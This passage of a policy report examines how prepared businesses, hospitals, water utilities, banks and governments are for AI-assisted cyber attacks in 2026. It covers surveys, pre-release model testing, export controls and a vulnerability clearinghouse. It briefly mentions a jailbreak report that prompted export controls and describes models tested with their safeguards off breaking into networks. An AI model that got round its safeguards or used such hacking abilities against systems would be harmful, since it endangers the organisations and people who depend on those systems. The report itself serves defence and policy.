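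This argument is strongest for installing patches and responding to an attack in progress, and weaker for the earlier steps. Engineers can look for flaws and draft patches on a copy of the code, where mistakes don't disrupt anyone. They can also test a patch by rerunning an exploit that worked before, which should now fail. That test won't show whether the patch broke something else, so a person still has to review the patch, but it gives an agent much clearer feedback than a live network does. The NCSC itself sees a role for AI in defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the two organisations' joint work, which covers uses such as making systems harder to attack.

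Schneier draws the opposite conclusion from the record patches, calling them a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Garrity also thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Newly published flaws rose 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but newly exploited ones rose only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

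Those numbers are evidence against the most alarming predictions, but they come from the first half of the year. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after it is published, and the data end before the period covered by the NCSC's November blog post, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The 1.3% also covers only flaws that researchers found with AI and then published, so it leaves out any that criminals found with AI and kept secret.

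Defenders may fare better in the longer term because old software contains a limited number of flaws. Once a maker has fixed one and users have installed the patch, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw. Defenders who fix decades of old mistakes could therefore leave attackers with much less to find, especially if they also use AI to check new code before release. Anthropic expects important software to become far more secure in this way, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws much faster than they patch them.

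That only works if programmers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. AI now writes much of the new code, and CSIS cites experts who warn that more than 10% of its output introduces vulnerabilities. CSIS still thinks AI can favour defenders if governments and companies act quickly, and it wants the US government to serve as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws to fix first. But it concedes that the best results for AI-enabled defence so far come from pilots and controlled settings, and that attackers could outpace defenders' existing procedures during the transition.

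Each side's argument fits some users better than others, depending on how quickly they can install patches. A person whose browser updates itself benefits from every flaw that AI finds, because the patch arrives before most attackers can exploit the flaw. A waterworks that restarts its controller once a year may be worse off after the same discovery. Attackers can study the patch on the day it comes out, but the engineers can't install it until the next restart.

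## How prepared companies and essential services are

Installing patches quickly is only one part of readiness. Most published figures on the other parts rely on what organisations report about themselves, which is the weakest way to measure readiness.

### Ways to measure readiness

The imaginary building-supplies company that lost its order database could have done well in a survey, because its director could truthfully have reported having backups and password rules. The director didn't know that the backup password was stored in a file on the gateway, so no questionnaire would have revealed this weakness.

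A certificate is somewhat better evidence. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies organisations that meet requirements in five technical areas, such as firewalls and limits on administrator rights. For the basic certificate, an outside assessor reviews the organisation's own answers. A stricter version adds hands-on tests. In a full audit, auditors inspect the actual settings and records, and would probably have found the company's unpatched gateway. But they tend to work through a list, and can miss mistakes that are dangerous only in combination, such as an old password in a file and a backup account with too many rights.

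An attack exercise is better at finding combinations like that. The company hires testers to break in as a criminal would, and learns whether its staff notice. Exercises are expensive, so mostly large organisations run them, and few publish the results because doing so would help real attackers.

Real attacks provide the strongest evidence of preparedness, at least for the organisations that suffer them. A company that restores its systems within a day of an attack has shown that it can recover quickly. If a company has had no losses, its defences may be good, or no capable attacker may have tried to breach them.

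### The 2026 surveys

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Between August and October 2025, the Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 heads of security and 105 chief executives.

That is a big improvement, but it concerns the AI tools that organisations use themselves. A company can vet its chatbot thoroughly and still be vulnerable to an AI-assisted attack on its gateway. The World Economic Forum also asked about resilience in general, and 19% of respondents said theirs exceeded their requirements, up from 9%, while 17% called it insufficient. Each organisation judged itself against its own requirements, so the growing confidence could reflect better defences or low standards. Ransomware badly disrupted the British retailers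 Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op in the same year.

Skills differed more between organisations that were confident in their resilience and those that were not than anything else the forum compared. Of those that rated their resilience highly, 78% had the skills they needed, compared with 15% of those that rated it insufficient. Even among the most confident organisations, only 44% rehearsed attacks or recovery with the partners they depend on.

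The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and, separately, 57 senior security leaders (SANS Institute, 2026). *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* reports that 95% of the leaders believed attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had shifted their priorities towards defending against it (Bromiley, 2026).

The 16% is about nine people, and it doesn't measure how many organisations have prepared. The leaders were describing how their priorities had changed over the past year, and 63% chose "towards using AI for defence". A leader who buys an AI system to spot intruders faster is also preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

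Among the practitioners, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Only 25% tracked what share of real threats their AI caught, and a team that measures only the hours saved could easily fail to notice that its tool misses half the threats.

Fourteen companies sponsored the SANS survey, including Google, Microsoft and the security company Fortinet, and most of them sell security products. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences. Of more than 1,500 security professionals, 46% felt inadequately prepared for AI-driven attacks, compared with 45% the year before and 60% in 2024. The figure was 77% in Japan and 21% in Brazil. Brazilian companies are unlikely to be that much better defended,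 so people in the two countries probably judge themselves differently. Respondents also ranked too little knowledge or use of "AI-driven countermeasures" among their main obstacles, a finding in which Darktrace has a commercial interest.

### Official figures from the UK

The UK's technology and interior ministries (DSIT and the Home Office) commission a better survey every year, though it still depends on what organisations say about themselves. Their *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) used a random sample of 2,112 businesses and weighted the answers to match the business population. The survey finished in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

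| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or sponsored it | Main finding on readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 leaders and experts in 92 countries | A non-profit | 17% called their resilience insufficient |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders | A training company, with 14 corporate sponsors | 63% saw significant shortcomings in AI defences |
| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security professionals | A company that sells AI-based defences | 46% felt inadequately prepared for AI-driven attacks |
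| DSIT and Home Office | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses | The UK government | 25% had a formal plan for responding to an incident |

Basic protections are fairly common among UK businesses, with 81% having up-to-date protection against malware and 74% keeping backups in the cloud. Only 47% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password and would make many stolen passwords useless. Although 72% said senior managers treated cyber security as a high priority, only 25% had a formal plan for responding to a successful attack.

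Large businesses were far more likely to have such a plan (76%) than businesses with fewer than ten employees (21%). Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan that covered cyber attacks fell from 53% to 44%.

The share of businesses with Cyber Essentials certification rose from 3% to 5%, and among large businesses it rose from 21% to 35%. However, 24% of all businesses said they had controls in all five areas the scheme covers. Only 17% had heard of the scheme, so some of the uncertified businesses that reported these controls could probably pass if they applied. Others would find that their controls were weaker than they thought.

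The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the figures clear and insightful but criticises how the government explains their uncertainty. The uncertainty is greatest for large businesses, because the sample included only 155 of them. A result of 35% from a group that small has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points.

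In the survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, but the median cost of the worst one was £0. The low median is weak evidence of good defences, since about half of the affected businesses had faced only phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick staff. One in 20 affected businesses, or roughly 30,000 across the country, put the cost of its worst incident at £4,000 or more. DSIT and the Home Office acknowledge that a survey of this size can miss the rare incidents that cost far more.

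### Hospitals

A hospital that loses its records may have to send ambulances elsewhere, postpone operations and treat patients without knowing their allergies, while a retailer that shuts down its website for a day loses a day's online sales. Criminals know that this gives hospitals a strong reason to pay a ransom. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, hospitals across England cancelled thousands of appointments.

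Old equipment with known flaws makes hospitals easier to attack, as with the eleven scanners described earlier. An AI agent can check every device on a large hospital's network in a night and find the one scanner that isn't properly separated from the rest of it.

Money is also tight in smaller care organisations. One small health and social care business told interviewers for DSIT and the Home Office that it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computers, given the state of the economy.

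A hospital that can't remove its security flaws has to be good at recovering from attacks. Geller (2026) reports in *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* that analysts at the credit-rating agency Fitch similarly concluded that resilience mattered more than prevention for healthcare and water organisations. But Fitch judges whether borrowers will repay their debts, so a hospital could restore its billing within a week and keep its rating even if delayed treatment had harmed patients.

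Hospital managers would learn more from a clinical rehearsal. They could switch off the records system in one department for a day and see whether doctors can still use paper to order blood tests and get the results. Staff could take part without knowing anything about AI. The main drawback is that a rehearsal takes time from nurses and doctors, who are already the hospital's scarcest resource.

### Water utilities

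In the last week of July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran.

US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script to exploit a type of device that had featured heavily in the attacks (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Water utilities run their pumps and valves with small specialised computers called programmable logic controllers. Attackers once had to buy such a device or study its manuals before they could attack it, but experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and knowledge they need. The warning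 doesn't establish that the script caused any particular disruption.

The damage was limited. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. This outcome is better evidence of readiness than any survey, but it is hard to interpret because the utilities may have contained the attacks well or the attackers may not have tried to do more.

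Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that dozens of utilities have had to take systems offline, run them by hand or suspend billing in recent years. Switching to manual operation means that prevention failed, but also that the utility could keep the water flowing without its computers. How long it can do so depends on its staff. If a utility has two operators and nine pumping stations spread over 40 miles, the operators can run the stations by hand for a night, but probably not for two weeks.

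Rural utilities are badly short of money and usually have no security specialist on staff, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). Small utilities often rely on remote access to their equipment because they have too few staff to be at every site, and each remote connection gives attackers another way in.

Organisations with industrial equipment often neglect its security, even when they are large. Among those in the World Economic Forum's survey, 32% monitored the security of their control systems, 20% had a team dedicated to it, and 16% reported on it to their board.

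Volunteers and industry groups have begun to help. The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched in August 2026, pays security companies to monitor rural utilities' networks and give advice, at no charge to the utilities. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states. This addresses the staff shortage by giving utilities without a specialist someone to watch for intruders. However, the state count doesn't show how many utilities have joined, and each utility still needs someone who can act on a warning at any hour.

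### Banks

Banks have far more money for security than hospitals or water utilities. In the UK, 54% of finance and insurance businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of all businesses. Financial regulators worry, though, about how much the banks have in common.

Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, one bank fails about every five years, and its customers can use another bank in the meantime. If all 20 instead depend on one cloud provider with the same 1% chance of an outage, each bank still fails as often on average, but all 20 fail together about once a century, and nobody can make a payment. A bank could not see this risk in its own record or remove it by improving its own defences.

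The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, notes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that banks often run the same or very similar software, so one flaw could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the registers may not cover the suppliers' own suppliers or widely used open-source code.

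One example the board cites was an accident rather than an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and, by some estimates, cost the largest US companies alone more than $5 billion. The incident shows why banks hesitate to install untested updates. Rules requiring them to test every change protect customers from such accidents but also slow urgent fixes.

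Smaller banks are worse off because some costs, such as software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, don't shrink in proportion to the bank. Many rely on information that larger banks share, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. Export controls could also cut off European banks' access to the leading models, which come mostly from the US.

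The European Systemic Risk Board raised its assessment of cyber risk to the financial system from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to a notice from Malta's financial regulator (MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, 2026). The European Central Bank also wrote to the large banks it supervises (Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*, 2026).

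On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions, released a letter that its chair, Andrew Bailey, had sent to the finance ministers and central bank heads of the G20. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets, especially because so many firms rely on the same few outside suppliers (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) adds that Bailey wants financial firms to be able to respond and recover, their critical suppliers to be resilient, and governments to support the safe release of new models.

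These warnings are judgements about what could happen. The European board's scenarios are hypothetical, and it gives no probabilities for them. It also notes that most past attacks on financial firms stayed local. But its argument about shared suppliers doesn't depend on the scenarios, and the attack on ConnectWise's backup service and its customers is a small example of the risk it describes.

### Who pays and who loses

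Many organisations underinvest in security because they pay for the protection, while their customers and neighbours bear much of the loss when it fails. This incentive exists even when an organisation understands the risks.

Suppose a payroll company has a 15% chance each year of a serious attack. The attack would cost the company £1 million in repairs and lost business, and cost its customers and their employees another £4 million in late wages, stolen identities and wasted time. Better security would cost £150,000 a year and cut the chance to 5%.

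- The company's expected loss falls by 10% of £1 million, or £100,000 a year. That is less than the security costs, so the company does better by not buying it.
- Everyone's expected loss together falls by 10% of £5 million, or £500,000 a year, which is more than three times the cost.

A well-informed director who cares only about the company's accounts would not buy the better security. More warnings about AI would change that decision only if they showed that the company itself would lose more than it thought. If AI doubled the chance of an attack both with and without the better security, to 10% and 30% respectively, the security would save the company £200,000 a year, enough to cover its cost. A rising threat therefore gives companies some reason to invest, but they will still spend too little whenever most of the harm falls on others.

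Customers could reward secure suppliers, but few check how secure their suppliers are. Only 15% of UK businesses review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% look further down the chain. Past experience is also a poor guide, because a business owner whose worst incident last year cost nothing has little reason to expect a disaster.

Governments can give companies more reason to invest in security by making them pay for their customers' losses, or they can require better security directly. Both are difficult. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried under President Biden to make water utilities adopt basic cyber security measures, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Insurance can also help if insurers insist on good security before they sell a policy, and 47% of UK businesses have some cyber cover. But an insurer that charges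 all companies the same regardless of their security would make the problem worse, because insured companies would lose even less from an attack.

Small organisations also struggle to get security expertise because they can't hire a fraction of a specialist. If a specialist costs £80,000 a year, a 20-person dental practice that hires one spends £4,000 per employee. A bank with 20,000 staff could hire 100 specialists for £400 per employee. The owner of the dental practice may also not know enough to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Making the practice liable for its patients' losses would give it a reason to improve its security, but not the money or knowledge to do so.

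The obvious answer is for organizations to share security services, through either a common monitoring service like the Water Watch Center or an outside contractor. The proportion of the smallest UK businesses with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year. But, as with banks, an attacker who breaks into one popular provider may reach all its customers.

### The National Academies' conclusion

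In June 2026 the National Academies concluded that "the baseline level of cybersecurity across society must rise". By this they mean better security practices, better-made software, faster responses to threats and more sharing of information about attackers. Security across society matters because strong defences at a large bank don't help much if attackers can get in through its suppliers.

The document is a rapid consultation by three experts, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna. Its terms of reference rule out formal recommendations, but it does set out what they think would help. Restricting AI chip exports and access to the best models could give defenders some time, but the National Academies don't expect such limits to last as the technology spreads. They place more emphasis on resilience. In the long run, they would like organisations to replace occasional checks with continuous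 ones, in which AI uses an up-to-date picture of the whole network to find and fix flaws and watch for intruders. Defenders could have a lasting advantage here because they can see their own systems better than an attacker can.

Dental practices and rural waterworks are a long way from being prepared. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) presents incentives as the key to changing this, and cites Bliss's warning that without them security would keep getting less attention than new capabilities. The paper draws this lesson from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Safer programming methods, reporting rules and cyber insurance followed only gradually, after major break-ins had shown the need for them. The paper argues that the stakes are higher now, because the US depends far more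 on its computers than it did then and AI's hacking abilities are spreading much faster.

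## How prepared governments are

To prepare for AI-assisted attacks, governments need to warn other organisations, test powerful models before release, coordinate repairs that no single company can manage, and defend their own systems. So far they have been much better at warning than at the other three. They have not yet funded and carried out several of the measures they announced in 2026.

### Warning other organisations

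In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. In its 2025 follow-up, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI tools would let a wider range of states and criminals break into systems. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit both forecasts. Neither gave figures, and predicting more attacks was fairly safe, but the NCSC was also right about how attacks would change.

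The warnings of 2026 were more urgent and more specific. Kendall and Jarvis sent their open letter on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The six signatories of the Five Eyes statement of 22 June included CISA's acting director and the head of the NSA's cyber security directorate. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the same day AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy.

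| Warning | Main audience | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis, April | UK business leaders | Discuss cyber risk at board level and rehearse an incident; get Cyber Essentials; follow NCSC advice and join its free Early Warning service |
| Five Eyes, June | Boards and executives | Disconnect systems that don't need to be online; patch faster; deal with unsupported systems; limit who has access; test response plans |
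| NCSC, December | All organisations, especially their technical teams | Shrink what the internet can reach and patch the rest within hours; take old systems offline; use passkeys or two-factor authentication; keep tested backups |

Most of this advice is old. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* describes the June guidance as largely unchanged for decades and notes that the agencies cited no secret evidence for their timetable. Standard good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen by November, so the advice's age is little reason to dismiss it.

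In June the agencies asked leaders to "accelerate" patching. By December the NCSC wanted organisations to patch internet-facing machines "within hours (rather than days)", according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news summary by the IT company KBY Technologies. In Verizon's data, the median organisation took 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting. Few organisations can close a gap that large by trying harder, which is probably why the NCSC put disconnecting machines ahead of patching them. Once a company takes a file server off the internet, protecting it from outside attacks no longer depends on how quickly the company can patch it.

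The NCSC also said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or a stricter standard for larger organisations. Only 5% of UK businesses hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, though many more have some of the protections it covers. But the agency said the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. It also says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

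An open letter cannot compel businesses to act, but a regulator can add pressure. The week after the ministers' letter, the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote to the operators of essential services that it oversees, repeating the ministers' concerns and expectations. Most businesses have no cyber security regulator. Kendall and Jarvis offered them free tools and pointed out that small organisations get free cyber insurance with a Cyber Essentials certificate. They also promised a National Cyber Action Plan and a law, then going through Parliament, to strengthen protection for critical services.

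#### The NCSC's view of the country

Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, said at the launch of its annual review in November 2026 that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). He expects more incidents because AI can find and exploit, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, not because it has invented new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

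"Tech on the cheap" describes both the hospital with eleven unpatched scanners and the company that never replaced its gateway. Both saved money for years, which seemed sensible because no attacker had the time to find the weakness. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience. A cyber security agency can be expected to want more spending on cyber security, but the NCSC also sees more of the country's serious incidents than anyone else.

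The problem was visible before frontier models could do much hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre's previous annual review recorded 50% more "highly significant" incidents than the year before. These are incidents that seriously affect government, the economy or the public. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) questioned whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough to keep up.

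### Testing models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. These arrangements were voluntary and fairly informal, and the White House decided it needed something more structured because of Mythos Preview.

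President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It sets up a process with several steps:

1. US agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners".
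4. Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The 30 days come before the first vetted defenders get the model, though people often describe them as a period before public release. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. If this period delays vetted defenders by a month while open-weight developers keep working, the defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of their head start. A May draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. A 90-day period could have used up as much as three-quarters of the head start.

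The month's delay may set a developer back less than it seems, because the developer can run its own final tests during that time, and open-weight developers who learn partly by copying released models would also have to wait. In return, the government can look for flaws in its own systems before the model is released.

#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the US. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban also covered some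 Anthropic employees.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the dispute was about a jailbreak. Amazon had apparently sent the government a report on it. CyberScoop found that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what Amazon's report described. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5, a model meant for vetted security work, although the Commerce Department's letter did not name the older Mythos Preview.

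The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out why the legal basis for the controls looks weak. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model weights would probably count, but a Fable user only sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the weights. The department that administers the rules has treated cloud computing as a service outside them, and has said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

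The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, which could eventually give away part of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program. The export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the US as a release of the source code, so it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count. One rule the letter cited covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries such as China and Russia, but the ban applied to all foreign nationals. At least one company sued, and since the controls lasted less than three weeks, the legal question may well come up again with another model.

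#### Licensing without published rules

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the list of partners with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers know what the government did to Anthropic.

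The Center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration on most things, but it concedes that another government might also have acted against the Anthropic models. It mainly objects to the secrecy. Without published rules, a president could give friends early access, or hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through, and no outsider could tell. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, returned to the subject in the legal publication Lawfare in October, when the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic things that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

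Critics with different politics share some of this worry. The James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing and came after customers had started using the model. Four days before the export controls, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose licensing without a legal basis. The Commerce Department avoided that problem, at least for a while, by using a law that Congress had written for another purpose.

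NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order. Any workable system of mandatory review would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the order creates one. The agencies have reason to keep the benchmark classified, since its tasks could contain unfixed flaws and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass. But the government could publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who decides, and how a developer can appeal, without telling an attacker anything useful. Developers would then know what to expect, and vetted defenders could plan for the date they would get a new model.

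#### The UK's testing institute

AISI has no power to stop a release. Its influence comes from telling ministers, the NCSC and the public what a model can do, and it has done this quickly. The ministers' April letter relied on its tests of Mythos Preview, and the NCSC's December advice came out on the same day as the Zero Energy results. Few other government measures have so clearly influenced later events.

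AISI's main difficulty is keeping up with the models. As KBY Technologies points out, the Zero Energy range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles in a little less than five months, so a range designed to be hard can be out of date by the time it is ready. The results also came after all three models tested had been released. By the time organisations could read what the models could do, other people were already using them, though the released versions had safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests.

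AISI also depends on access to foreign companies' models. RUSI notes that the US order puts the US government ahead of every other partner, and the June export controls showed how abruptly foreigners can lose access. AISI was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, without its safeguards, so the unpublished framework evidently does not rule out all such testing.

Other countries are considering their own institutes. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the debate in Germany is moving towards a purely technical body. Interest groups want to keep it separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it enough to cooperate. The UK chose a similar model. This model makes cooperation easier, but the institute can act on a bad result only by publishing it.

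### Coordinating repairs and responses

#### The US clearinghouse

Several companies may scan the same open-source library with similar models and report the same flaw, leaving the maintainer to read duplicate reports. A clearinghouse could check and merge the reports, then send the fix to everyone who uses the library. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that specialises in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be valuable if the government did it well.

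The June order required the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up such a clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Companies join voluntarily. According to The Record, Carnegie Mellon University's software institute helped build the platform that takes in reports, and a second system lets participants share and rank flaws securely until a patch is ready.

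At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving information on vulnerabilities and prioritizing patches, according to CyberScoop. In August, though, Cybersecurity Dive found little public information about it beyond the text of the order. By September, a law firm's briefing, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), was presenting Gold Eagle to companies as one of several new ways to report flaws that AI had found. The clearinghouse is therefore accepting reports, but showing that it gets flaws fixed sooner would require figures like those on Anthropic's dashboard, such as how many reports it receives, how many are duplicates, and how many have led to a patch.

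The order brought no new money, and all of its measures depend on funds that Congress has already granted, according to the Federal Register text. It directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law, which was due to expire in September 2026, that protects companies from some legal risks when they share threat information. A senior official told reporters in July that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law, according to The Record.

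#### CISA's capacity

Much of the practical work falls to CISA. Besides helping to run the clearinghouse, it must issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, expand their AI-based defences, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. In the autumn it was responding to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack frameworks.

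CISA lost about 30% of its staff in 2025, shrinking from about 3,400 people to about 2,400, after the Trump administration encouraged federal employees to leave and cut some programmes. The administration also asked Congress that year to cut nearly $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion. With the same workload, each remaining employee would have over 40% more to do, and the workload has grown since then.

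CSIS calls the changes in the federal cyber workforce an "unprecedented upheaval", but is somewhat optimistic because the June order directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring of security specialists. But new recruits take time to become useful. An engineer who has spent ten years learning how water utilities work knows whom to call when a pumping station stops responding, and a replacement will need years to build the same contacts.

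#### Rules in the EU and China

The US mostly asks companies to cooperate, while the EU requires it. Its NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and public administration. They must manage their cyber risks and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to products. From 11 September 2026, it requires their makers to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, also within 24 hours, to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

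These rules give the EU a firmer legal basis than the US has for finding out what attackers are doing, but putting them into practice has been slow. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still formally pressing 19 of the 27 to finish. The Commission took four weeks to confirm the AI-assisted attack on its own systems in October 2026. Rules also do little to speed up a response if nobody at the authority can act on a report that arrives at night.

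China goes furthest. Since September 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, even if nobody is exploiting them and no patch is ready. In principle this gives the Chinese government the most complete knowledge of software flaws of the three, which it could use to warn people who use the software. But researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with organisations that work with China's civilian intelligence service, which could use unfixed flaws to spy on those people.

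The US has a milder version of the same conflict of interest, because the NSA spies on foreign networks and also helps to run Gold Eagle. US intelligence agencies have sometimes kept zero-days for their own use. CSIS argues that they should not keep any found during government reviews of new models, because a rival state with its own model could find the same flaws within months. Restricted models strengthen this argument. An agency could reasonably hope to be the only one that knew about a flaw when finding it took a rare expert a year, but it has less reason to hope so now that an open-weight model might find the same flaw within months.

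Companies also have to trust a clearinghouse before they will use it voluntarily. If they suspect that the NSA will hold on to their reports, they can send them to the software's maker instead.

### Governments' own systems

Older audits found that governments were poorly defended. In January 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in 58 critical government IT systems. Departments were also running at least 228 old systems without knowing how vulnerable they were, and one in three cyber security posts was vacant or held by a temporary worker. In the US, the Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that agencies had not carried out about 35% (567 of 1,610) of the cyber security recommendations it had made since 2010.

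Both audits predate Mythos Preview by more than a year, so they do not measure how prepared governments are at the end of 2026. But departments usually need years to replace an old system, so it would be surprising if most of the 228 old systems had been replaced.

CSIS says the AI model Mythos Preview was reportedly able to break into the most sensitive classified US systems within hours. The report gives no details of the test, so it is unclear whether the model started with an account inside the network, which would have made the task much easier than starting from the internet. Even so, classified networks usually have stricter controls than the networks of a tax office or city council.

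#### US states

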